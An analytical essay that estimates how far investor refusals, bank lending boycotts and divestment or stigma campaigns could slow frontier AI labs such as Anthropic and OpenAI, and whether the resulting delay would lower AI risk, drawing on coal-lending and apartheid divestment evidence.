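Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work on decision theory, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans and views on safety, or to take part in work that he thought increased AI risk. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. All these reasons would apply even if another investor supplied all the money he withheld.

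Tallinn had assumed that Dai had in mind something like functional decision theory, in which a person chooses as if setting the policy for everyone who reasons in the same way. Tallinn accepted that his own investment was open to criticism on that view, because if his choice also determines what similar investors do, he should consider what would happen if they all refused. Dai rejected this argument because he thinks people differ so much in their values, beliefs and attitudes to risk that one person's choice determines almost nothing about anyone else's.

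But a united refusal doesn't depend on this theory, because a few wealthy people who know one another can agree not to invest. Tallinn noted that his own policy had in practice resembled those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

Whether such an agreement would have left Anthropic short of money depends on how much venture investors were willing to invest at the time. Cohere, whose founders included former Google researchers, raised $40 million in September 2021. Adept, which had founders from OpenAI and Google, raised $65 million in April 2022. Venture capital was available to new labs, as Tallinn said, but these rounds were only a third to a half the size of Anthropic's first round. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, so they could probably have raised more than Cohere or Adept.

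Other investors are less likely to have replaced all of FTX's $500 million. Even the critic granted that, in the year before ChatGPT, Anthropic could probably have raised only "a few hundred millions" from venture investors. That would easily have covered the first round, but perhaps only half of the two rounds combined. If Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX had all refused, Anthropic would probably still exist, but it might have had several hundred million dollars less to spend before ChatGPT made fundraising easy.

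### Anthropic's listing

By November 2026 Anthropic had more willing buyers than shares to sell. It had planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but it sold 980 million at $83 after demand that press reports put at six to seven times the shares on offer (Financial Express, *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO*). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). After the $81.3 billion listing and the $26 billion private sale, Anthropic's cash and short-term investments rose from $131.8 billion to $237.2 billion (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic’s Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO*).

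Suppose a campaign had persuaded investors to withdraw $1 billion of orders. Reports put total orders at nearly $500 billion, so each dollar ordered bought about 16 cents of shares on average. The withdrawn orders would therefore have bought only about $163 million of shares. The remaining orders would still have covered the offer more than six times, so other buyers would have taken every share.

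Anthropic would have raised less only if weaker demand had led it to lower the price or sell fewer shares. Demand did affect both. At the original size and the top of the original price range, the listing would have raised about $64 billion, $17 billion less than it did. As a rough guide to the effect, if the banks running the sale had expected orders for three times the original offer, or about $193 billion, actual orders were 2.6 times what they expected. The price rose by 6.4 per cent and the total raised by 26 per cent.

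If removing orders affects the sale as much as adding them does, withdrawing $1 billion of orders lowers the price by about 0.01 per cent, or one cent a share. Anthropic then raises about $10 million less, or about $39 million less if it also sells fewer shares, although it can sell those shares later. The investors gave up $163 million of shares, so other buyers would replace between 76 and 94 per cent of that money.

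The true replacement share was probably higher. Anthropic's shares closed 17 per cent above the $83 listing price on their first day, which means many investors would have paid more. With that much unmet demand, the banks would have had no reason to lower the price if orders had been $1 billion smaller.

However, the reported orders exaggerate demand. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, warned that they were padded and not binding. A fund that expects to receive a sixth of its order has good reason to order six times what it wants. If investors on average wanted only a third of what they ordered, real demand was about $167 billion, or twice the value of the shares available. A boycott would then have needed to remove about $85 billion of real demand to leave shares unsold. That is less than the $419 billion that the reported orders imply, but still more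 than any campaign could expect to remove.

Padded orders can also make a campaign look more successful than it is. If a pension fund cancels a $1 billion order, organisers may claim to have withheld $1 billion, even though the fund would have paid Anthropic less than $200 million.

It would be no easier to limit funding by persuading individual investors not to buy shares. Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of its listing, or about $16 billion, for them, but institutions would have bought any shares they didn't take.

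### Banks that stopped lending to coal companies

The best evidence that refusal can work comes from bank loans to the coal industry. After the Paris climate agreement of 2015, many banks adopted policies that limited or ended their lending to coal companies. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) examined what happened to the borrowers. It matched 126 policy statements from 82 banks with 7,023 loans and 12,886 bonds that 486 coal companies took out or issued since 2005. The banks with policies had once provided 60 per cent of the industry's debt.

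The policies varied widely. The Japanese bank MUFG ruled out financing new coal power plants and mountaintop removal, a destructive kind of mining, but little else. Barclays also refused to finance new mines and set a timetable for dropping companies that earned much of their revenue from coal. Green and Vallee scored each policy from 0 to 1, based on the fraction of a list of typical coal deals that it banned. At their strictest, MUFG's policy scored 0.14 and Barclays' scored 0.93.

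They then worked out how exposed each coal company was:

exposure = sum over banks of (bank's share of the company's past borrowing × bank's policy score).

A company that had borrowed half its money from each of these two banks would have an exposure of about 0.54. Exposure is based on borrowing between 2009 and 2013, before the policies existed, so a company could not lower it by changing banks later.

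Green and Vallee compared companies of similar size in the same country and year. A simple comparison over time would be misleading, because coal companies might have borrowed less as their business declined. They also compared the same company's borrowing from different banks in the same year, and found that it borrowed less from the banks with strict policies. A fall in the company's need for money would not explain that difference.

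An increase in exposure of one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies, cut annual borrowing by about 20 per cent. Green and Vallée revised this to about 15 per cent in slides from September 2024. The effect was stronger for small companies and for those that depended most on coal. Companies did not detectably replace the lost loans by borrowing from banks without strict policies or by selling shares, although the later results showed a small shift towards lenders other than banks.

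The loss of finance also made companies more likely to close coal power plants. After 2015, a plant was 41 per cent more likely to close in a given year if its owner's exposure was one standard deviation higher. Green and Vallee first estimated that the policies had prevented about one gigaton of carbon dioxide emissions from coal plants by 2021. In the published article, they put the reduction in emissions from energy production at 0.62 gigatons.

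These results compare coal companies that had strict banks with other coal companies. They do not directly measure how much of the withheld money other funders replaced. If some of the loans those companies lost went to their competitors, the industry as a whole lost less than the comparison suggests.

In one case from the slides, the American mining company CONSOL Energy renewed a $400 million credit line, and nine banks that had provided about $280 million of it left, some of them because of coal policies. Four of the remaining banks lent more and five new ones joined, adding about $140 million between them. This replaced half the lost money and left CONSOL with a credit line of $260 million.

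Other campaigns against lending have achieved less. *Can Banks Save Mountains?* examined earlier policies against mountaintop-removal mining and found no meaningful change in average lending or mining, although large banks and banks under media pressure were more likely to cut their loans. Green and Vallee also cite research on Operation Choke Point, in which the US Department of Justice pressed some banks to stop serving certain kinds of businesses. The borrowers replaced all the lost credit because few banks took part. To work, a boycott by lenders seems to need strict policies and the participation of most of the important banks.

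### How far data-centre lending resembles coal lending

Data centres, like coal plants, cost a great deal to build and earn the money back over years, so their owners often borrow. Green and Vallee expect their results to carry over to other industries that need a lot of capital and depend on banks for it. Few banks can arrange AI loans on the scale of the $63 billion deal for Anthropic's Broadcom chips.

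The main difference between AI and coal companies is that AI companies have more sources of funding. The largest can sell bonds or spend their own earnings, and Anthropic can borrow from investment firms as well as banks, with Broadcom guaranteeing much of the debt. Coal companies had few such options, and their industry was losing political support as their banks withdrew.

Smaller cloud companies that build data centres and rent them to the labs look more like the coal companies that suffered most. Many make little profit and rely on borrowing to buy chips. If several large banks refused to lend to them, their projects could be delayed or they could have to pay more interest. But a lab that cannot rent from them may be able to rent from Google or Amazon instead, and a data centre that loses one lab as a tenant can take another. Green and Vallee mention a similar problem in heavy industry,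 where companies under environmental pressure sold their polluting plants and the new owners polluted just as much.

Campaigners would also have to keep banks from leaving the boycott. Columbia SIPA's *Green Hushing in the Financial Sector* discusses departures from the Net Zero Banking Alliance, a group of banks that had pledged to align their lending with climate goals. Six large US banks had left it by 2025. AI lending is growing quickly and earns banks large fees, so banks would be more tempted to leave an AI boycott than they were to leave a coal boycott.

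### Replacement shares for new money

The estimates below are judgements based on the cases above. The low estimate is 50 per cent both for an early round that all safety-minded investors refuse and for loans to smaller cloud companies. The first assumes that venture investors would have replaced half of what Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX put into Anthropic, and the second comes from CONSOL's credit line.

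| Money refused | Low replacement share | Middle | High | Lab or borrower's loss per $100 million withheld, middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early round, one investor refuses | 80% | 95% | 100% | $5 million |
| Early round, all safety-minded investors refuse | 50% | 75% | 100% | $25 million |
| Large listing with heavy demand | 76% | 95% | 100% | $5 million |
| Loans to smaller cloud companies, most large banks refuse | 50% | 75% | 95% | $25 million |
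| Supplier-guaranteed loans, or bonds of the largest technology companies | 90% | 98% | 100% | $2 million |

Investors in the listing paid for only about a sixth of the shares they ordered, so an investor who refused to buy would have withheld that fraction of its order. Losing $25 million in loans harms a company less than losing the same amount in a funding round, because it would have had to repay the loans with interest.

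In every case, the middle estimate of the lab's loss is larger than the $1 million it loses when investors sell $100 million of existing shares. But the two largest losses occur only if nearly all the relevant funders refuse together. OpenAI and Anthropic are also long past their early rounds, so investors can now refuse early-round money only to new labs.

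## From less money to slower development, and from slower development to lower risk

AI labs turn money into better models mainly by buying computing power. A lab that loses funding trains its next model on fewer chips, or waits until it can afford the chips it wanted. The wait is short if the lab's budget is growing quickly.

### From a smaller budget to a delay

Suppose a lab's compute grows by a factor of g each year, and a loss of funding lowers it once by a fraction c. Compute then goes on growing at the old rate from the lower level, so the lab reaches each later level late by

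delay in years = −ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(g),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If compute grows fivefold a year, a cut of 10 per cent delays the lab by about 24 days, and a cut of 1 per cent by about 2 days. Delaying it by a full year would take a cut of 80 per cent, because the lab would then need a year of fivefold growth to get back to where it started.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the chips, money and data behind AI, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year. Its 90 per cent confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold, which puts the delay from a 10 per cent cut between 21 and 28 days.

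Labs also get more out of each chip by improving their algorithms and training data. If this software progress triples the value of a given amount of compute each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the lab makes up a 10 per cent cut in about 14 days. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of software progress, all roughly threefold to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a higher best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold.

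| What grows each year | Delay from a 1% cut | Delay from a 10% cut | Delay from a 50% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 5 times | 2.3 days | 24 days | 5.2 months |
| Training compute, 5 times; software, 3 times | 1.4 days | 14 days | 3.1 months |
| Training compute, 5 times; software, 10 times | 0.9 days | 10 days | 2.1 months |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold, 2.5 times | 4 days | 42 days | 9 months |

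The last row treats the whole industry as one lab. The supply of chips grows more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs, partly because labs have been training each model for longer. Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer at about nine months, a limit that labs may reach around 2027. Without this lengthening, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, and a 10 per cent cut would cause a delay of 30 days instead of 24.

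A campaign might instead keep the growth rate lower for years. If a lab's compute grows fourfold a year instead of fivefold, after three years it has grown 64-fold instead of 125-fold. The lab is then about five months behind where it would have been, and it falls another seven weeks behind every year. A lasting rise in the cost of capital could therefore matter more than one failed funding round.

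### Whether software slows down too

The shorter delays in the table assume that software keeps improving at its old rate when chips are scarce. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a shortage may also slow software progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model that assumes it does. The model measures capability by time horizon, the time a human needs to do tasks that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

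In Whitfill and colleagues' model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by software quality, and the compute available for experiments determines how fast software improves. If compute doubles half as often, time horizon therefore also doubles half as often. Human researchers can make up for a few of the missing experiments, so they estimate that the growth rate of time horizon would fall by 45 per cent instead of 50 if staff numbers kept rising at the old pace. A lab could therefore offset almost none of a cut through better software, and a 10 per cent cut would again cause a delay of about 24 days.

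Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on only two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and they call the evidence limited. Models within each family were trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Time horizon rose with compute in a fairly regular way, although it levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, AI succeeds at month-long tasks half the time by 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay is seven years. A funding campaign could not be expected to cause a slowdown that large, but the forecast shows how long a delay slower compute growth could cause.

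The model excludes the possibility that AI systems could speed up AI research without more chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said this had begun, and that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. If so, a lab short of money could recover faster than the model predicts.

But some software improvements give their full benefit only with more compute. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The transformer needed about a sixth as much compute as the older design in a small training run, and a twenty-sixth as much in a run 30 times larger. A lab that cannot afford the larger run loses part of the gain from its own research.

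### What $1 billion buys

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. A dollar spent on AI chips also buys 49 per cent more performance each year, according to Epoch AI, so Anthropic's compute is growing roughly sixfold a year.

A loss of $1 billion is 2.5 per cent of Anthropic's yearly compute spending. It delays the company by about five days, or by about two days if software improves tenfold a year regardless of the loss. The same loss delays the industry by seven to 13 hours when measured against the roughly $730 billion that the four largest technology companies plan to invest in 2026. The figure used for the hypothetical campaign described earlier, one day per $1 billion, lies between these estimates. A boycott that costs Anthropic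 $25 million delays it by about three hours.

These delays last only if the budget stays the same proportion below what it would otherwise have been. If Anthropic raises $1 billion next year instead of this year, it catches up, and only the models it trains in the meantime are late.

They also assume that a lab would have spent the lost dollar on compute, which is doubtful for Anthropic at present. The $237 billion it held after its listing would pay for about a year and a half of compute, even if its compute bill kept growing fourfold a year and its customers paid nothing. Its customers paid $17 billion in the third quarter, well above its compute bill for the quarter.

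OpenAI has less to fall back on if investors cut funding, but its revenue is growing fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that its annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in a year, although serving the new customers also costs money. But if a funding cut makes a lab's models fall behind, the lab may lose customers and have less to spend the following year.

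Even a lab with unlimited money has to wait for chips and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Its *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied the borrowing behind Anthropic's expansion and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. In one deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to buy chips for Anthropic to lease. They expected to pay out about $24 billion of it by summer 2027, as the equipment arrived. A lender who turns Anthropic down today does not affect deliveries that others have already financed.

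The same deal suggests how much lenders could slow Anthropic by charging more. One group of investors lent $24 billion at 5.75 per cent with Broadcom's backing, while another lent $4.5 billion at 8.5 per cent without it. If the first group had also charged 8.5 per cent, the extra interest would have been $660 million a year. That is less than 2 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending, or about three days of delay. Without Broadcom's backing, the investors might also have lent less, which would have slowed Anthropic more.

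A lab's managers decide which activities to cut. Suppose research and serving customers each use half of the lab's compute. If a 10 per cent cut comes entirely from research, research compute falls by a fifth, and the delay is about 51 days instead of 24. If the lab limits free use of its products instead, research may not slow at all. A lab that needs sales to pay next year's bills has reason to protect its products from cuts, but it also needs better models to keep its customers.

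### The case for slowing down

Delay lowers risk if people use the time to make AI safer. Researchers can study how models deceive their users or escape their controls, and legislators can write rules before the most dangerous systems exist. Governments that distrust each other can work out how to check that both sides are keeping an agreement.

Amodei made this case in September 2026. He wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considers current models far more useful for research. On this view, a month of delay is worth much more now than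 it was when Tallinn and FTX were funding Anthropic.

Others want far more time. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a plan for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" that would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland does not believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with confidence how to align AI much more capable than people.

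Amodei wants labs to take the time to make their models safe and to let outside evaluators with employee-like access confirm that they have done so. A funding boycott also delays development, but it doesn't commit labs to either step, and it leaves them less money to spend on safety.

Delaying development by a year requires an 80 per cent cut in compute if software progress depends on compute, and a 93 per cent cut if software triples in value each year regardless. Even a delay of a few days could be worth something, because research, lawmaking and diplomacy all continue during that time, and each has a small chance of producing something useful.

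### Who gets ahead

Cautious labs may lose money first. Campaigners can most easily persuade investors who already worry about AI, and several of these investors backed Anthropic because they thought it would be careful. If they are the only ones to withdraw, a careful lab loses money and influential safety-minded owners, while its rivals are unaffected.

How much harm this does depends on whether a careful leading lab makes the others safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says it does, because rivals copy safety practices that attract staff and customers. He thinks this "Race to the Top" works best when the careful company leads, though he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws other labs into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence.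 He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the first race doesn't make up for the second.

The forum post *A frontier AI company should shut down* goes further, arguing that a leading lab should close and announce that nobody knows how to make its product safe. The author thinks this would show governments that the danger is real and show other labs that coordination is possible. One commenter imagined a rival chief executive responding the next day by claiming to have a new safety technique and asking for investment. Another expected the US government to demand the lab's models, chips and research and pass them to a better-connected developer. Someone replied that there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance this would not happen.

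The argument for a lab to close depends on the public warning it would give by doing so. A lab that runs short of money gives no such warning and is more likely to tell investors that everything is going well. A boycott therefore carries most of the same risk that a less careful company takes over, without the warning that might justify that risk.

Development could also move to states. Amodei opposes stopping because he believes authoritarian governments must not build advanced AI first. He supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports his view that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for this to be an immediate problem, as he writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

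There is some evidence that China has fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest known AI data centre, in Tennessee. But a developer can make up for fewer chips with better software. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability is falling. If it falls 60-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is about seven months behind. If it falls tenfold, the developer is a year behind, and if it falls threefold, about two years.

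Lifland accepts that the American lead is shorter than the slowdown he wants. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Nobody knows exactly how long the American lead is, so even a short delay could lose it.

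### Safety budgets and idle chips

A lab under financial pressure might cut its safety team first, because safety research brings in less revenue than a better product. Amodei warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. A well-funded lab can also afford to stop when something goes wrong, while a lab short of cash might carry on. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, for a little more than two weeks.

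The fear that a lab short of money would cut safety research is reasonable, but it is a guess about what managers would do. The leading labs have grown so steadily that there is little experience of what they cut when money runs short. Chips are the largest expense, so dismissing a few hundred safety researchers would save little, and it would damage the lab's reputation with staff and customers. *A frontier AI company should shut down* also argues that the labs' safety research does little to reduce the risk of AI taking over, in which case losing some of it would matter less.

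Another objection is that chips may pile up while labs are short of money. Suppose labs keep their training runs the same size for a year while the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.5. When funding returns, they can rent the extra chips and immediately train a much larger model. Most of the delay disappears, and capabilities jump, so researchers have less opportunity to study intermediate models. Software that works best at a large scale would make the jump bigger.

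This is a more serious problem for a ban on large training runs than for a shortage of money, because labs with less money order fewer chips, and manufacturers eventually build fewer. But other customers could buy some of the chips that labs cannot afford, and labs could rent them later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. A boycott of labs alone leaves more idle or rentable capacity than one that also reaches chipmakers and data-centre builders.

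### Cutting one lab or all of them

A delay to one lab does not delay AI progress by the same amount. If the lab is in the lead,

delay at the frontier = the smaller of the lab's own delay and its lead over the next lab.

Suppose the leading lab is two months ahead of its nearest rival. If losing funding delays it by 24 days, the frontier arrives 24 days late, but if the delay is three months, the frontier arrives only two months late because the rival gets there first. If the lab that loses money is in second place, the frontier may not be delayed at all, although the leader might feel less pressure to hurry. Rivals could also speed up by buying the chips that the lab can no longer afford.

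A funding cut that slows every lab equally delays the whole frontier without changing which labs are ahead. This is closest to what Amodei proposes, since he wants labs in democratic countries to agree on limits, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. He argues that coordination would let developers slow down without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

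Investors cannot easily cut every lab's budget equally, even if they treat every lab alike. OpenAI recently spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned, so outside money covered about half its spending. If all labs lost 10 per cent of their outside funding, OpenAI's budget would fall by about 5 per cent, delaying its development by about 12 days. Anthropic could draw on its cash and Alphabet could pay from its profits, so neither would have to slow down.

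Whether that makes the world safer depends largely on whether OpenAI is more careful than the companies that would gain on it. The same question applies to a boycott of Anthropic alone. In both cases, a change in which company leads could matter more than the few days of delay.

### A range for each month of delay

One can write the risk reduction per month as

The reduction in risk from a month's delay (R) equals the benefit of the extra time minus the expected increase in risk from a less careful developer taking the lead. That expected increase is the chance that the delay gives such a developer the lead, multiplied by the extra risk if it does.

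Neither Amodei nor Lifland estimates how much a month of slowdown lowers the risk, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. The example uses a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade higher than that. If 18 months of well-used time would halve the risk, each month lowers it by about 0.3 percentage points. R has this value when every developer slows down together, because no developer takes the lead.

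Now suppose only American labs slow down, and their lead over China is equally likely to be any length from zero to 24 months. A one-month delay then gives them about a 4 per cent chance of losing the lead. If a less careful leader adds 10 percentage points to the risk, the expected harm is 0.4 points, and R is about −0.1. But Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so slowing American labs should slow Chinese developers too. If this halves the chance of losing the lead, R becomes about +0.1. At that value, a day's delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by about one in 30,000.

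A reasonable range for the reduction in risk from each month of delay is −0.5 to +0.5 percentage points. The upper end assumes a 20 per cent risk that 20 extra months would halve, with no rival catching up. The lower end assumes that the extra time produces nothing useful and that each month carries a 5 per cent chance of losing the lead to a developer who adds 10 points of risk. A plausible middle value is +0.1 for a funding shortage that slows American labs together. Zero is a better starting point for a cut to a single lab, adjusted up or down depending on how careful that lab is.

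Lifland and the planners of the US–China slowdown are near the top of the range, provided that China also slows down. Amodei expects a coordinated slowdown to lower risk, but expects a halt to raise it if an authoritarian state then passes the United States. According to the post on shutting down, even one lab stopping alone would lower risk, while the commenters who expect a reckless rival to replace that lab think risk would rise. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", which puts him near the bottom of the range. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

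## Public campaigns: divestment, boycotts and stigma

A campaign that costs the labs almost no money could still lower AI risk by damaging their reputation. If many people come to see frontier AI as disreputable, good engineers may prefer to work elsewhere, and politicians have less to lose by regulating it. Investors who expect regulation will pay less for the labs' shares, whether or not they agree with the campaigners.

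People who favour divestment in other industries often defend it for its political effects. Kinder and Domini, two prominent advocates of socially responsible investing, wrote in 1997 that nobody in their field was trying to raise companies' cost of capital. They thought the political action that came with divestment was more effective. *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013) quotes them to support the same view.

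The possible gain from politics is

expected delay = p × L,

where p is how much the campaign raises the chance of a law and L is the delay the law would cause. Suppose a law would slow every American lab by six months. The hypothetical $1 million campaign described earlier delays AI by about seven minutes through the money it withholds. It would achieve as much by raising the chance of the law by one in 37,000. If it raised the chance by one in 1,000, the expected delay would be more than four hours. The law would also slow American labs together, which is more likely to reduce risk than slowing one of them. But a campaign that annoys voters or legislators could make the law less likely by just as much.

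Nobody can measure such small changes in probability directly, so the argument depends heavily on what earlier campaigns achieved.

### South Africa under apartheid

In the 1980s, campaigners urged American universities, churches and cities to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. About 150 educational institutions had done so by the end of the decade, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?* Campaigners also pressed the companies to leave the country.

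*The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) tested whether the boycott of South Africa did any financial damage. If investors expect a boycott to cost a company money, its share price should fall when they learn of it. The paper examined announcements of pressure from legislatures and shareholders, and announcements by companies leaving South Africa. It found little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets.

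The companies did so little business in South Africa that the boycott barely affected their value. Teoh and colleagues suggested that the boycott had mainly moved shares and operations to "more indifferent investors and countries". Welch still held this view in 2014, when he told a Los Angeles audience that activists should look for other ways to achieve their goals (Liu, 2014, *Professor gives lecture on limited fiscal impact of divestment*).

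Share prices from the campaign to divest from South Africa are weaker evidence about AI than they first appear. A manufacturer could leave South Africa and lose very little, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no business besides AI. Share prices also don't measure the campaign's effect on the South African government. In 1986, at about the time that Harvard and Columbia were selling shares, Congress restricted loans and exports to South Africa, overriding President Reagan's veto with votes from both parties. Divestment helped keep apartheid in the news, but so did sporting boycotts and protests inside South Africa, and price data can't separate their contributions.

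The evidence of financial harm is stronger for the banks' withdrawal. By one count that Ansar and colleagues cite, American banks' loans to South Africa fell from $4.7 billion in 1984 to $3.2 billion at the end of 1985. Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its loans in August 1985, and most of the other American banks that were still lending soon followed. The share of South Africa's debt that fell due within a year rose from 56 per cent in 1982 to 82 per cent in 1986. The government had to restrict the movement of capital and negotiate with more than 300 banks.

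However, Teoh and colleagues counted only $1.3 billion of loans from the American banks they studied, less than 6 per cent of what South Africa owed abroad. Several other countries had debt crises in the same decade, and some banks may have left simply because they feared they would not be repaid. Ansar and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive.

### Tobacco, fossil fuels and restrictive laws

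Ansar and colleagues at Oxford expected the new campaign against fossil fuel companies to move little money. University endowments and public pension funds had about $12 trillion, of which at most $240–600 billion was in oil and gas shares, and past campaigns suggested that few of these investors would sell.

Tobacco was the main example. Over about three decades, roughly 80 of the nearly 1,000 funds and organisations that could have sold their tobacco shares did so, selling about $5 billion worth at the prices of the time. In 2013 the big tobacco companies were worth $500 billion, and their value had grown by nearly 15 per cent a year since 1995.

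Ansar and colleagues thought stigma would do far more damage than the sales. Suppliers, staff and customers avoid companies with a bad reputation, and politicians do not want to be seen with them. Ansar and colleagues compared ExxonMobil with the Russian oil company Rosneft, which produced slightly more oil. Investors valued Exxon at about $6 per barrel of reserves and Rosneft at $2.50, a gap they attributed to the stigma of poor corporate governance. But the Russian state controls Rosneft, so investors had reasons other than stigma to doubt that they would receive the profits.

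The paper's boldest claim is that campaigns won restrictive laws in "almost every" case reviewed, but its own summary of nine campaigns only partly supports this. The summary lists new laws or high taxes for alcohol, tobacco, Sudan and South Africa. It gives no political outcome for biotechnology, gambling, nuclear power or pornography, and most arms companies escaped disapproval altogether.

The claim was stronger in press coverage. Caldecott said that campaigns had won such laws "in every case", according to Mongabay's *Divestment campaign could cause considerable damage to fossil fuel industry* (2013). Common Dreams (2013) said that profits would suffer in the long run and companies would change their behaviour. Ansar and colleagues had written that stigma could cost fossil fuel companies billions but was unlikely to threaten their survival. The environmental group WWF-UK helped fund their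 research.

Even where a law followed, divestment may not have caused it. Congress passed the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act in 1969, well before American health organisations sold their tobacco shares in the 1980s and Harvard sold nearly $58 million worth of its own in 1990. Several public pension funds sold in the mid-1990s partly because the Food and Drug Administration had moved towards regulating tobacco in 1994, which made future profits uncertain. Alcohol taxes are centuries older than any campaign against alcohol shares.

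Sudan is a clearer success for campaigners because the law Congress passed in 2007 was about divestment itself. But Chinese and other Asian state oil companies kept producing oil there.

Testing whether campaigns cause laws requires comparing industries or countries that had a campaign with similar ones that did not. Ansar and colleagues made no such comparison and chose a qualitative discussion over statistics. Green and Vallee's research on coal lending has a comparison group, but it measures the effects of strict bank policies, not how far public campaigns persuaded banks to adopt them or whether any law changed as a result.

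Companies can also shed a bad reputation. Philip Morris once drew most of the public's disapproval of cigarette makers. That disapproval fell after it bought food companies, even though its share of the cigarette market was higher than ever. Ansar and colleagues expected a few fossil fuel companies to become scapegoats while others escaped the stigma. An AI lab could similarly deflect criticism by pointing to its medical research or to a rival that behaves worse.

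### Geoffrey Miller's case for stigma

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks moral stigma could slow AI more than even the harshest regulation. He made the case in a 2023 essay for an Open Philanthropy contest on when AI would match human abilities. He argues that people treat harmful things as evil and avoid anyone connected with them. Mass unemployment, sexual uses of AI, or killings with hacked cars and drones could turn this reaction against AI companies.

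Miller expects stigma to drive away many of the labs' staff. AI researchers are used to being admired, and they could earn a good living in computer games or cybersecurity without embarrassing their families. Ethical funds could add AI to the industries they exclude, alongside tobacco and weapons. Rich families who invest for their grandchildren would have a special reason to avoid AI, since the industry might kill those grandchildren. Because disgust spreads by association, the share price of a large company such as Google could fall until the company closed or sold its AI lab. Chip suppliers, law firms and banks might refuse to deal with the labs for the same reason.

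He also thinks governments find it easier to ban what people already condemn, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s. If people in both China and the United States came to see advanced AI as evil, their governments could agree on limits, and citizens would report anyone who broke them. That would reduce the risk of one country slowing down and the other overtaking it.

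Chemical weapons and cloning were easier to ban than AI would be, because hardly anyone depended on them in daily life. ChatGPT alone has about 900 million weekly users. Miller would answer that enough unemployment or violence could turn even users against AI.

One reader who agreed with most of the essay worried that people may not become angry until they realise AI is about to take their jobs, and that soon afterwards they may have no economic power left to use against it. Miller hoped for "just the right amount" of stigma, enough to pause AI for a few decades without anyone getting hurt, but the reader doubted that anyone could control public anger so precisely.

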